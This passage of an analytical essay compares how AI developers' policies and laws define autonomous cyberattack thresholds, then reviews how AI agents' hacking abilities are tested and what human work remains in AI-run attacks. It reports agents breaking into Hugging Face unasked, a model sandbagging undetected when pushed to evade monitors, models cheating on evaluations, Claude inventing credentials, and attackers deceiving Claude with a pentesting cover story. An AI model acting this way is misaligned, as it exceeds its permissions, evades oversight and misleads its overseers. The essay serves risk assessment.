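Two parts of this wording have no counterpart in OpenAI's cyber thresholds. First, Anthropic calls its column "capability or usage threshold", and two of the conditions, reliance and access, are about usage. The same model can therefore meet the threshold when it is used in the company's training cluster but not when it is used in a customer's spreadsheet. Second, the row applies whether someone directed the system towards sabotage "deliberately or inadvertently". This covers both an insider who trains a model to commit sabotage and a training process that produces such a model by accident, so the developer does not have to work out in advance whether a person would intend the harm.

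None of the table's four rows covers cyberattacks. A model could match Astra's hacking skills without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's main policy, unless those skills also made sabotage plausible. The policy covers only the worst outcomes, which Anthropic describes as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

Anthropic's cyber tiers are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the framework sorts models into tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic wrote it to comply with the law and regards the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary view of best practice. Anthropic still considers cyberattacks important, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes rules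 for the largest developers, includes cyber as one of four catastrophic risks.

### Cyber thresholds that assume an attacker

Google has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI, away from automation by the model and towards help for attackers. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had one cyber level for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations and another for a model that enabled an amateur to carry out severe attacks. By September 2025, Google DeepMind had replaced both with a single "uplift" level, based on the additional harm expected from high-impact attacks.

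The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes cyber risk as the risk of models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack". It lists this risk under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's abilities to cause harm. This covers an agent that executes an entire attack for a criminal, if that counts as assistance, but not an agent that breaks into a company unasked, because then there is no threat actor.

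Google's framework has a chapter on misalignment, but the levels in it measure stealth, situational awareness (how well a model understands its own circumstances) and the ability to do AI research, not hacking. The cyber level falls under misuse, and Google requires protections against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders, not for internal use or further development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test. In such a test, Google's rules would not have required those protections even if the model had reached the cyber level, though the rules on securing the model itself would still have applied.

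Amazon's 2025 framework combines the two ideas. Amazon compares the help a moderately skilled attacker gets from the model with publicly available research and existing tools. But the model's help consists of discovering valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation. The attacker is formally the actor, though most of the harm may come from the automation.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, instead defined its cyber threshold in terms of automation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers with capability thresholds, including G42. METR also observes that two of them, xAI and Magic, rely much more on benchmark scores than the others do. Using a score avoids arguments about words like "assist" and "autonomously", but someone still has to decide how much human help to allow during the test.

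### The Beijing red lines

Both kinds of wording already appeared together in 2024. That March, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, agreed on five red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing.

The line on weapons covers help given to people: no AI system should substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction. The line on cyberattacks covers what the system does itself. It should not be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". This line doesn't specify an attacker, a baseline or a minimum level of defence, and it doesn't require novelty. A "serious" loss is also far smaller than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An agent that robs ordinary companies with old techniques would therefore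 cross this line, although OpenAI would classify it only as High.

A third red line concerns systems that copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The scientists asked for both approval and assistance, so a system that could copy itself unaided would cross the line even if it always asked permission first. The remaining two red lines concern seeking power and deceiving designers or regulators. The one on power is about propensity, because it covers what a system does rather than what it is able to do.

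### Laws in California, New York and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and it lets them choose their own thresholds. The legislators defined the risk itself. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

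- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engage in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California thus treats weapons and cyberattacks differently, as the scientists in Beijing did. The clause on assistance covers a chatbot that coaches someone through making a nerve agent, but none of the three clauses covers one that coaches someone through a billion-dollar cyberattack, because a person oversaw the conduct. The clause on unsupervised conduct covers both delegated and undirected harm, because it doesn't depend on who wanted the result.

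The legislators also included a baseline, but only for information. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. They set no baseline for the model's conduct, so a developer cannot argue that human criminals could have carried out its agent's cyberattack anyway.

New York's legislature passed a different definition in its RAISE Act in 2025. It covered conduct with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. The harm had to reach 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. The definition covered a much broader range of crimes than California's. The amended act follows California's definition closely, so most of the difference is gone, including a useful alternative description of the human involvement that must be absent.

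The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks. The first is the risk of "enabling" large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by automating the discovery of flaws. The second is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An agent that robs a bank for a criminal is a cyber risk, however little the criminal does, while an agent that robs the bank unasked points to loss of control. The EU separates these cases because only the first involves a person who wanted the harm, whereas California groups them together because no person did the work in either.

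The EU code also lists the level of human oversight among the conditions developers should consider when assessing a model. It treats oversight as a matter of degree, while California's definition requires a yes-or-no judgment.

| Text | Assumed actor | Human input allowed | Target's difficulty | Novelty or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High cyber | None | Unclear ("automating") | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations | Larger scale |
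| OpenAI, Critical cyber: exploits | None | No intervention | Hardened critical systems | Unknown flaws in many systems |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber: attacks | Whoever sets the goal | A high-level goal | Hardened | New strategy |
| OpenAI, Long-range Autonomy | None | No direction | As in the High thresholds | Long sequence of actions |
| OpenAI, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | None, or whoever instructs the model | An instruction, at most | None | Severe harm in total |
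| Anthropic, misaligned systems | None needed | Unstated | Assets the system can already reach | Higher odds of global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, automated research | None | No researchers, or unstated if progress doubles | None | Whole staff, or twice the progress |
| Google, cyber risk | Threat actor | Any | Unstated | Severe harm |
| Amazon, cyber | Moderately skilled person | Any | High-value flaws | New flaws |
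| Beijing, cyberattacks | None | None | None | Serious financial loss |
| California, unsupervised conduct | None | Nothing "meaningful" | None | Over 50 people or $1 billion |
| EU, cyber offence | Malicious actor | Any | Includes critical systems | Large and sophisticated attacks |
| EU, loss of control | None | Depends on oversight | None | Unstated |

### An attack with a few human approvals

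Suppose an operator tells an agent to steal payment data from a bank. The agent works for nine hours and takes 600 steps. It stops to ask for permission before it uses a stolen password, before it enters the payment system and before it copies the data. The operator reads and approves each request. The theft causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The SB 53 clause applies only if there was no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision. The operator knew what was happening and could have stopped the attack at three decisive moments, which seems to count as oversight. On the most natural reading, the attack therefore falls outside the clause, even if the model did 597 of the 600 steps without anyone's involvement. It also falls outside the other two clauses, because it involved no weapon of the listed kinds and the agent obeyed its user throughout.

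The legislators did not define "meaningful" oversight. The most workable meaning is probably that the person understood what the agent was about to do and could have changed the outcome. The state-sponsored group that left most of its tactical work to Claude would probably meet that standard, but someone who clicks "yes" hundreds of times without reading would not. Another reading counts oversight as meaningful only if it serves as a check against harm, so a thief's approval of a theft would not qualify. But neither would the oversight of a criminal who dictated every command to the agent, and the clause would then cover nearly every cyberattack that involves a model.

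The approvals matter much less when a developer assesses its model in advance, because the law is about foreseeable risk and a short script can replace a person who only answers "yes" three times. If the model can carry out the attack with those approvals, the developer should foresee that someone will remove them. The developer can also check how much the operator adds by repeating the test with automatic approval. If the success rate falls, the operator was adding something, such as by rejecting a plan that would have set off an alarm.

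The number of approvals matters more once harm has occurred, because California also requires developers to report certain incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Whether an attack fits the clause on unsupervised conduct then depends on what happened in that attack. A developer could therefore have had a duty to prepare for such an attack but have no duty under that clause to report the one that occurred.

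The same three approvals lead to different conclusions under OpenAI's different wordings. On a strict reading, the agent did not act "without human intervention", because it stopped and a person let it continue. It could still have acted "without a person guiding each step". Whether it acted on "only a high level desired goal" depends on whether permission counts as further guidance.

### What "without human intervention" leaves open

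People also do things before, between and after an agent's runs, and the thresholds rarely mention this work.

The exploit condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model", so OpenAI evidently does not count a person connecting the model to its tools as intervention. But tools can contain a lot of human skill, which is why two agents built on the same Claude model performed so differently in the university hacking contest. A general web browser and command line would leave most of the attack to the model, whereas a program that an expert had written for one bank's software would already contain part of the attack, even if nobody intervened during the run.

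Credentials raise a similar difficulty. An agent that starts with an employee's login has skipped the break-in, so its attack is hardly end-to-end. OpenAI's description of Astra begins "with the right tools and access". "Access" might mean permission to use the model without its usual restrictions, or a position inside the target's network. The model does much less of the work in the second case.

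The term "high level" does not specify how detailed the goal may be. "Disrupt this bank's payments" is a goal, while "Get into this server through its outdated login page, then look for the payment database" is closer to a plan, although it also fits in one sentence. The 2023 framework at least named a detailed strategy as the other end of the scale. The current wording does not specify how OpenAI would classify an instruction between the two, or whether the operator may answer the agent's questions.

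Restarting an agent takes no skill at all, yet it can change the result more than anything else on this list. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether "can" means once in 50 attempts or most of the time. When attackers target a copy of a program that they control, failures cost them only money, so they could realistically make many attempts. Against a live bank, the first failures might alert the defenders, and later attempts would then succeed less than 5% of the time.

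After many attempts, someone also has to choose which result to use. This is often trivial for exploits, because a program can check whether each one opens the target machine. Choosing among attack plans is harder. Suppose an agent writes 20 plans, each with an independent 10% chance of being sound. There is an 88% chance that at least one is sound, so an expert who could always recognise a sound plan would succeed that often. A novice who picked at random would succeed 10% of the time. The agent's work is the same in both cases, so the difference of 78 percentage points comes from the expert's judgement.

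OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to decide case by case whether a model that had human help during tests has reached a threshold, because the test scores that OpenAI sets in advance only indicate that it may have. The group can therefore classify a dangerous model as Critical even if someone restarted it 50 times or gave it a password. But outsiders can't tell from that label how much help the model had unless OpenAI also publishes what people did during the tests.

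## Measuring what a model can carry out alone

To find out what a model can do without an operator's help, testers connect it to tools, give it a target and leave it to work. Before the run starts, though, people choose the target, build the environment and decide what counts as success, and in some tests they also do the hardest part of the attack.

| Kind of test | What the agent gets | What counts as success | What people have already done |
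|---|---|---|---|
| Single puzzle | A small system containing a secret string of text | Reading the string | Planted a weakness and narrowed the search |
| Exploit-writing benchmark | A program, its source code and details of a known flaw | Taking control of the program | Found the flaw |
| Open-ended search for flaws | Real software or hardware and a security goal | Breaking the protection | Chosen the target and set up a copy to attack |
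| Cyber range | A foothold in a simulated network | Completing a chain of steps, up to full takeover | Got into the network and built a route through it |

### Single puzzles

The smallest tests are puzzles that security professionals call capture-the-flag challenges. The agent has to exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to read a "flag", a string of letters and numbers. Scoring is easy because the agent either has the string or doesn't.

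The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has 96 tasks of this kind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* grades them by the experience a person would need to solve them, from a technical background with little security knowledge up to ten or more years in the field. No model could solve the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

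Scores this high leave little room to tell newer models apart. OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag set for this reason (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Irregular, a security company that tested Astra with OpenAI, still runs 22 short tasks, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On these few tasks, Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It barely improved on evasion, which in security usually means avoiding detection, averaging 52% to Sol's 51%.

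An agent given a puzzle can also assume that a solution exists and keep looking for it, whereas someone attacking a real system may be searching for a flaw that isn't there.

### Writing exploits

An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw in software to take control of it. In ExploitBench, a public benchmark, the agent has to write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The agent gets the source code, a short description of each flaw and the change that fixed it, but no working example. So people have already found each flaw and shown the agent where it is.

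Graders check for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any command the agent likes. The agent has five attempts at each flaw. If any of them ends in full control, the flaw counts as 1; otherwise it counts as

milestones reached in any attempt / 16

and the final score is the average over the 41 flaws. An agent that reached 12 milestones on every flaw and never took control would score 75%, so a high score need not mean many working exploits. A perfect score does mean that the agent took control at least once for every flaw.

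ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents were working on when they broke into Hugging Face, is stricter. In each of its 869 challenges, an agent must take control of a remote target and gets no credit for partial progress. A second AI system checks that the agent used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the challenges and Sol on 30.3%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside summary of OpenAI's figures.

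Retries raise scores on all these benchmarks, though less than they would if every task were equally hard. On SRE-Bench, where agents work out what a program does without its source code, Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt. With equally hard tasks, four independent attempts would have raised that to about 96%. Sol reached 68.7% because some tasks were easy for it and others were nearly out of reach, and retrying helps little with the second group. Astra went from 88% to 99.2%.

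Irregular's FrontierCyber suite is closer to what an attacker faces, because nobody has planted or pointed out a flaw. The agent gets current software or hardware and a goal that testers can verify. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra did better on the Hard ones (39%) than on the Medium ones (30%). Human predictions of difficulty are therefore a rough guide at best to what a model can solve. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges.

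Tests on real software don't always reproduce the conditions of real use. In one of Irregular's cases, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in the part of a common browser that runs web-page code and used it to run its own code. The testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox, the layer that confines such code. In an ordinary installation, the attacker would have needed another flaw to get out of the sandbox.

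### Cyber ranges and "The Last Ones"

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can run attacks safely. An AI agent attacking the network has to find its way between machines, keep track of what it has learned and recover when something fails. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and ends with the takeover of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

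In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22, and in April 2026 it became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a later checkpoint (a further-trained version) of Mythos Preview.

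The improvement between the two versions of Mythos, from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10, could partly be luck, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%). However, the later version also finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure was no evidence about its skill with the industrial equipment further in.

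A long chain of steps makes completion rates very sensitive to small changes in reliability. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, and any failure ended the attempt, the chance of finishing would be

P = s³²

where s is the chance of completing each step. Finishing 30% of the time takes an s of about 96.3%, and finishing 60% of the time takes about 98.4%. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can recover from mistakes, so these are not estimates of Claude's reliability. They do show how a model can seem to go quickly from failing at long attacks to completing most of them.

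Newer models have nearly reached the limit of this test too. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. As of October 2026, AISI's blog had no scores for Astra on AISI's ranges. The closest published results come from Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

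AISI's testers gave the model an explicit instruction to attack and a starting point inside the network, both of which a real attacker would have to find elsewhere. So although "The Last Ones" covers far more of an operation than a puzzle does, it is not end-to-end. The testers also built the network so that a route to the final objective existed.

### Ranges with active defenders

AISI's cyber ranges have no security staff or defensive software, and AISI doesn't penalise models for actions that would set off alarms. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defences, but had published no results from a defended range on its blog by October 2026.

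In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an attacking agent on undefended networks, then on some of the same networks with AI agents defending them. The attacker had an entry point and a set of objectives but no script. The defenders closed weaknesses, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack. In one arrangement, a single defender had full control of every machine; in another, each machine had its own defender.

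Adding defenders cut the attacker's success from 41–100% across the scenarios to 0–55%. On two of the networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, it fell from 100% to zero under the best defensive arrangement. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took control of all 16 machines without defenders and none with them. In a scenario modelled on a large company, defenders reduced the number of machines it took control of by 45% and slowed its progress to a third of the speed.

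The zeros are less conclusive than they look. On the networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker had only 60 minutes, so a defender who delayed it for an hour would have scored the same as one who stopped it permanently. Part of the effect must also come from defenders repairing weaknesses, which makes the network harder to attack even if nobody notices the attacker. Most of the researchers work for the robotics security firm Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which sells such exercises, and both companies stand to gain if people think static ranges are obsolete.

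Even so, a model's score on an undefended range poorly predicts how it would do against a defended one. The quality of the defence also mattered, and good detection could make no difference if the response was poor. A smaller model called alias2-mini defended those same two networks as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did. In the company scenario, it noticed the attacker ten times faster than Claude had, but then locked itself out and failed to replace stolen passwords. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

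### Time horizons

A time horizon summarises many tests in one figure. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI timed experts on over a third of its single puzzles and estimated the times for the rest. It then fits a curve to how a model's success falls as tasks get longer. One simple form of such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

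where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is 50%. For an 80% chance, the task has to be shorter:

t₈₀ = h / 4^(1/b)

A model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours has an 80% horizon of 1 hour if b is 1. If success falls more steeply, with b at 2, the 80% horizon is 2 hours, and if b is 0.5, it is only 15 minutes. Comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon can therefore rank them wrongly. If the steepness stays the same from model to model, both horizons double at the same rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that both were doubling every 8 months.

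The 50% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can easily retry, and the 80% figure to one who will get a single chance. Both figures measure how long tasks take an expert, not how long the agent works. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. AISI doesn't calculate horizons from its ranges because it has only two.

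In February 2026 AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time at 80% to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. A horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software tasks.

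Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above the trend, but AISI is cautious about concluding that a new, faster trend has begun. Only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 always solved five of them. Estimating the limit of a model's ability requires tasks it fails, and these models rarely failed, so AISI could tell that they were far up the scale but not how far.

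### Small budgets and weak effort

AISI estimated those horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit restricts how long an agent can work. The limit makes models of different ages comparable, but it also makes them look weaker. For the most advanced models, raising it to 50 million tokens lifts the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because it exceeds the length of the longest task AISI had in May.

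A token limit stops long tasks first. On AISI's security tasks and METR's software tasks, an agent typically needed thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute and millions for work that takes an hour. No model AISI tested finished the task "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it.

The token limit also distorts the trend, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend that doubles every 4.7 months would double about every 3 months if it were 60% steeper. Attackers have little reason to keep to a tester's limit. AISI reports that, at advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated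 $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download.

More tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it gives access to the target. On HealthBench, a set of health-care tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Avoiding detection may be more like the HealthBench tasks, since an intruder often can't tell whether anyone has noticed. If so, larger budgets would raise scores on undefended ranges more than they would help against a defended network.

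Poor elicitation lowers scores in other ways. AISI uses only simple software around the model and expects better software to raise the results. A model may also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag on tests without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra sandbagged in its cyber tests, where it was the highest scorer. But if testers can't detect sandbagging, a low score is weaker evidence of safety.

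Cheating, by contrast, can raise a model's score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution. AISI reads the transcripts to keep successful cheating out of its scores, but cheating badly affected METR's evaluation of Sol. Such shortcuts are also a safety problem in themselves.

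Testing with too little effort and testing against easy targets are errors that do not cancel out, because they affect different conclusions. When the budget is small, a model's failures are doubtful but its successes still count. Success on an undefended network is also doubtful, while failure there is strong evidence of weakness if the testers made a serious effort. A developer therefore needs large budgets and good tools to judge that a model is below a threshold, and hardened test systems to judge that it has reached a threshold for attacks on hardened systems.

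### How OpenAI judged Astra

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical, it relied on a few days of internal test results and expert opinion. It published evidence only with its firmer judgement on 1 September and the system card two days later.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected, with good reason, that the model had learned about these flaws in training (contamination). In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, then remembered a different published flaw and took control through that one. This is a real ability that an attacker could use, but it is weak evidence of how Astra would do on software whose flaws nobody has written about.

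So OpenAI built a newer set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 11.5%, according to noze. The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't show how much of Astra's first score came from memory, because the two scores were probably calculated differently and the newer flaws may be harder. The older score counted the best of five attempts, whereas OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of taking full control. The new figure is probably an average over several attempts, since 39% of 20 is not a whole number. Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol, and this comparison is more reliable because both models faced the same 20 flaws.

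During this test, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its exploits. The test did not require finding unknown flaws, so this was early evidence of the ability described in the Critical threshold's exploit condition.

The expert-led assessments tested that ability directly on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra could browse the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Its attack on the browser escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

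### How far the experts steered it

OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra only for safety and to validate its results. They could not give it ideas or expert knowledge, or influence where it looked. These rules are a serious attempt to remove human guidance. OpenAI points out that a researcher working with an agent normally directs it towards a familiar weak spot and stops it from following dead ends.

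People still chose the targets, supplied the source code and set up debugging tools. An attacker could do the same for open-source software, so this help matters less there. But for closed-source software, having the source code would be a large advantage.

Humans also contributed to the browser test once after it started. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then determined that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked it to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. This second request counts as an intervention on the strictest reading of "without human intervention". However, it does little to weaken the claim that Astra did the technical work, because it contained a goal and apparently no technical advice, and an operator with no expertise could have discovered the same problem by trying the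 exploit on an ordinary copy of the browser.

More importantly, OpenAI describes these two successes without giving a success rate over all the targets and attempts. Two successes in two attempts would show that the ability exists, and so would two in forty, but an attacker's costs would be much higher in the second case.

### Which Critical condition the evidence supports

The evidence mainly supports the condition about exploits. That condition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, so the case depends on more than the browser and the operating system. In an internal test of 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses, Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on 1. All but one of the flaws in the test were unknown. But OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs, which sit inside further layers of protection, so they are not good examples of hardened critical systems.

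Irregular found more unknown flaws, including in a widely used database and a mobile phone, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. The two may define "hardened" differently, or Astra may have needed access to the public internet, which it had in OpenAI's tests but not in Irregular's. OpenAI reported the more demanding result and had a greater interest in how its product looked, although a Critical label brought it delays and stricter duties. Astra's ability against hardened software is best treated as demonstrated on a few targets and not yet confirmed by Irregular.

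There is much less evidence for the other condition, which concerns new attack strategies carried out from start to finish. Gaining full control of a computer from an ordinary account is only one stage of an attack. Irregular's multi-stage scenarios cover more, but Irregular does not describe the targets as hardened or the successful strategies as new. OpenAI needed to meet only one of the conditions to apply the label, so the lack of evidence for this one does not undermine it.

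### A cheaper model at the same level

In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for operating desktop software, and judged that it too meets the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI's example of work for Terra is copying details from invoices into accounting software. Terra costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold*), which OpenAI says is a tenth of Astra's price per token.

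Help Net Security reports the judgement without any cyber test results, so readers can't tell from its account which condition Terra met or by how much. Terra's other scores suggest a somewhat weaker model. It solves about half the tasks in a difficult coding test, and OpenAI recommends Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol for the most complex programming. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra.

Price does not appear in the Critical definition, but it changes what an attacker can do with a model. Suppose that one run of Astra has a 40% chance of producing a working exploit and that a run of Terra uses as many tokens but succeeds only 6% of the time. Ten runs of Terra cost the same as one of Astra, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

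1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%

The weaker model would be better value if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the software, where failures alert nobody.

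## How much human work remains in cyberattacks run by AI

Easy retries help only an attacker who has a target and a use for the result. In a test, evaluators choose the target and don't use the result. In a real attack, someone has to choose the target, use the result and do several other jobs. The skill these jobs require determines how many people could launch an attack.

| Job | When intent is enough | When it takes skill |
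|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Any victim will do | The attacker wants particular secrets and has to know who holds them |
| Setting up the tools | Someone else has published a ready-made attack program | The attacker has to build one, or get around a model's refusals |
| Approving risky steps | The answer is always yes | The attacker has to spot the step that would alert the defenders |
| Correcting errors | Software can check the result, as with a password that either works or doesn't | The agent is stuck, or has made a plausible claim that is wrong |
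| Using or selling the result | The aim is destruction, or the agent earns money directly | The attacker has to find buyers, negotiate a ransom or interpret documents |

An attacker needs a little money as well as intent, because running agents requires servers and a model. Attacks also involve different kinds of skill, so someone can be good at selling stolen records without ever having written an exploit.

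### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main source for the best-known cyberattack run by AI. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. It judged the group, which it labelled GTG-1002, to be Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

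The operators had written software that split each attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude, which mostly used ordinary open-source security tools. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work (the hands-on steps of the break-ins) and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It inferred this partly from the pace of the requests, which peaked at several operations a second. People still chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take and keep.

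These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter runs, people accounted for 3 to 5% of the time. That is less than Anthropic's overall estimate, probably because the estimate also covers starting each campaign.

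Even so, the campaign may have depended heavily on skilled people. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and the figures for tactical work exclude the effort of building the attack software. The remaining 10 to 20% of the tactical work may also have been indispensable and required skills that most people lack.

Claude's unreliability also kept people involved. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The second error is harder to catch, because a short script can test a password, but only someone who knows the subject will recognise that a supposed secret is already public.

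Outsiders have had to take most of this on trust. Anthropic didn't name the victims, and it has a commercial interest, since it ended its account by urging security teams to use AI for defence. The US Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* notes that some researchers doubt whether the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. The doubts about success are understandable because a handful of 30 targets is a modest result for a state-sponsored group. They matter less for autonomy, because an agent can do nearly all of the work in an attack that fails.

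### Attacks with less human input in 2026

GTG-1002 had to build its own attack software, but a year later anyone could download something similar. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program published that July, which directs several AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in networks. Its developer intended it for penetration testing, in which a company pays or permits someone to attack it. The developer took it down in October after criminals adopted it, but copies still circulate. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the attacker has to supply one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek, partly because these models, as far as the FBI could tell, didn't object to tasks framed as penetration testing. The operator therefore needs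 much less trickery to get the model to cooperate.

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* quotes an FBI warning that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. The known users are limited evidence for this. They include Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda, two groups that Microsoft and CrowdStrike link to China and that are unlikely to consist of novices. South Korean police also arrested seven people over attacks, mostly using ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations, but it is unclear how skilled they were. These cases show that ARTEX saves experienced attackers time, but it is harder to tell whether it enables beginners to carry out attacks.

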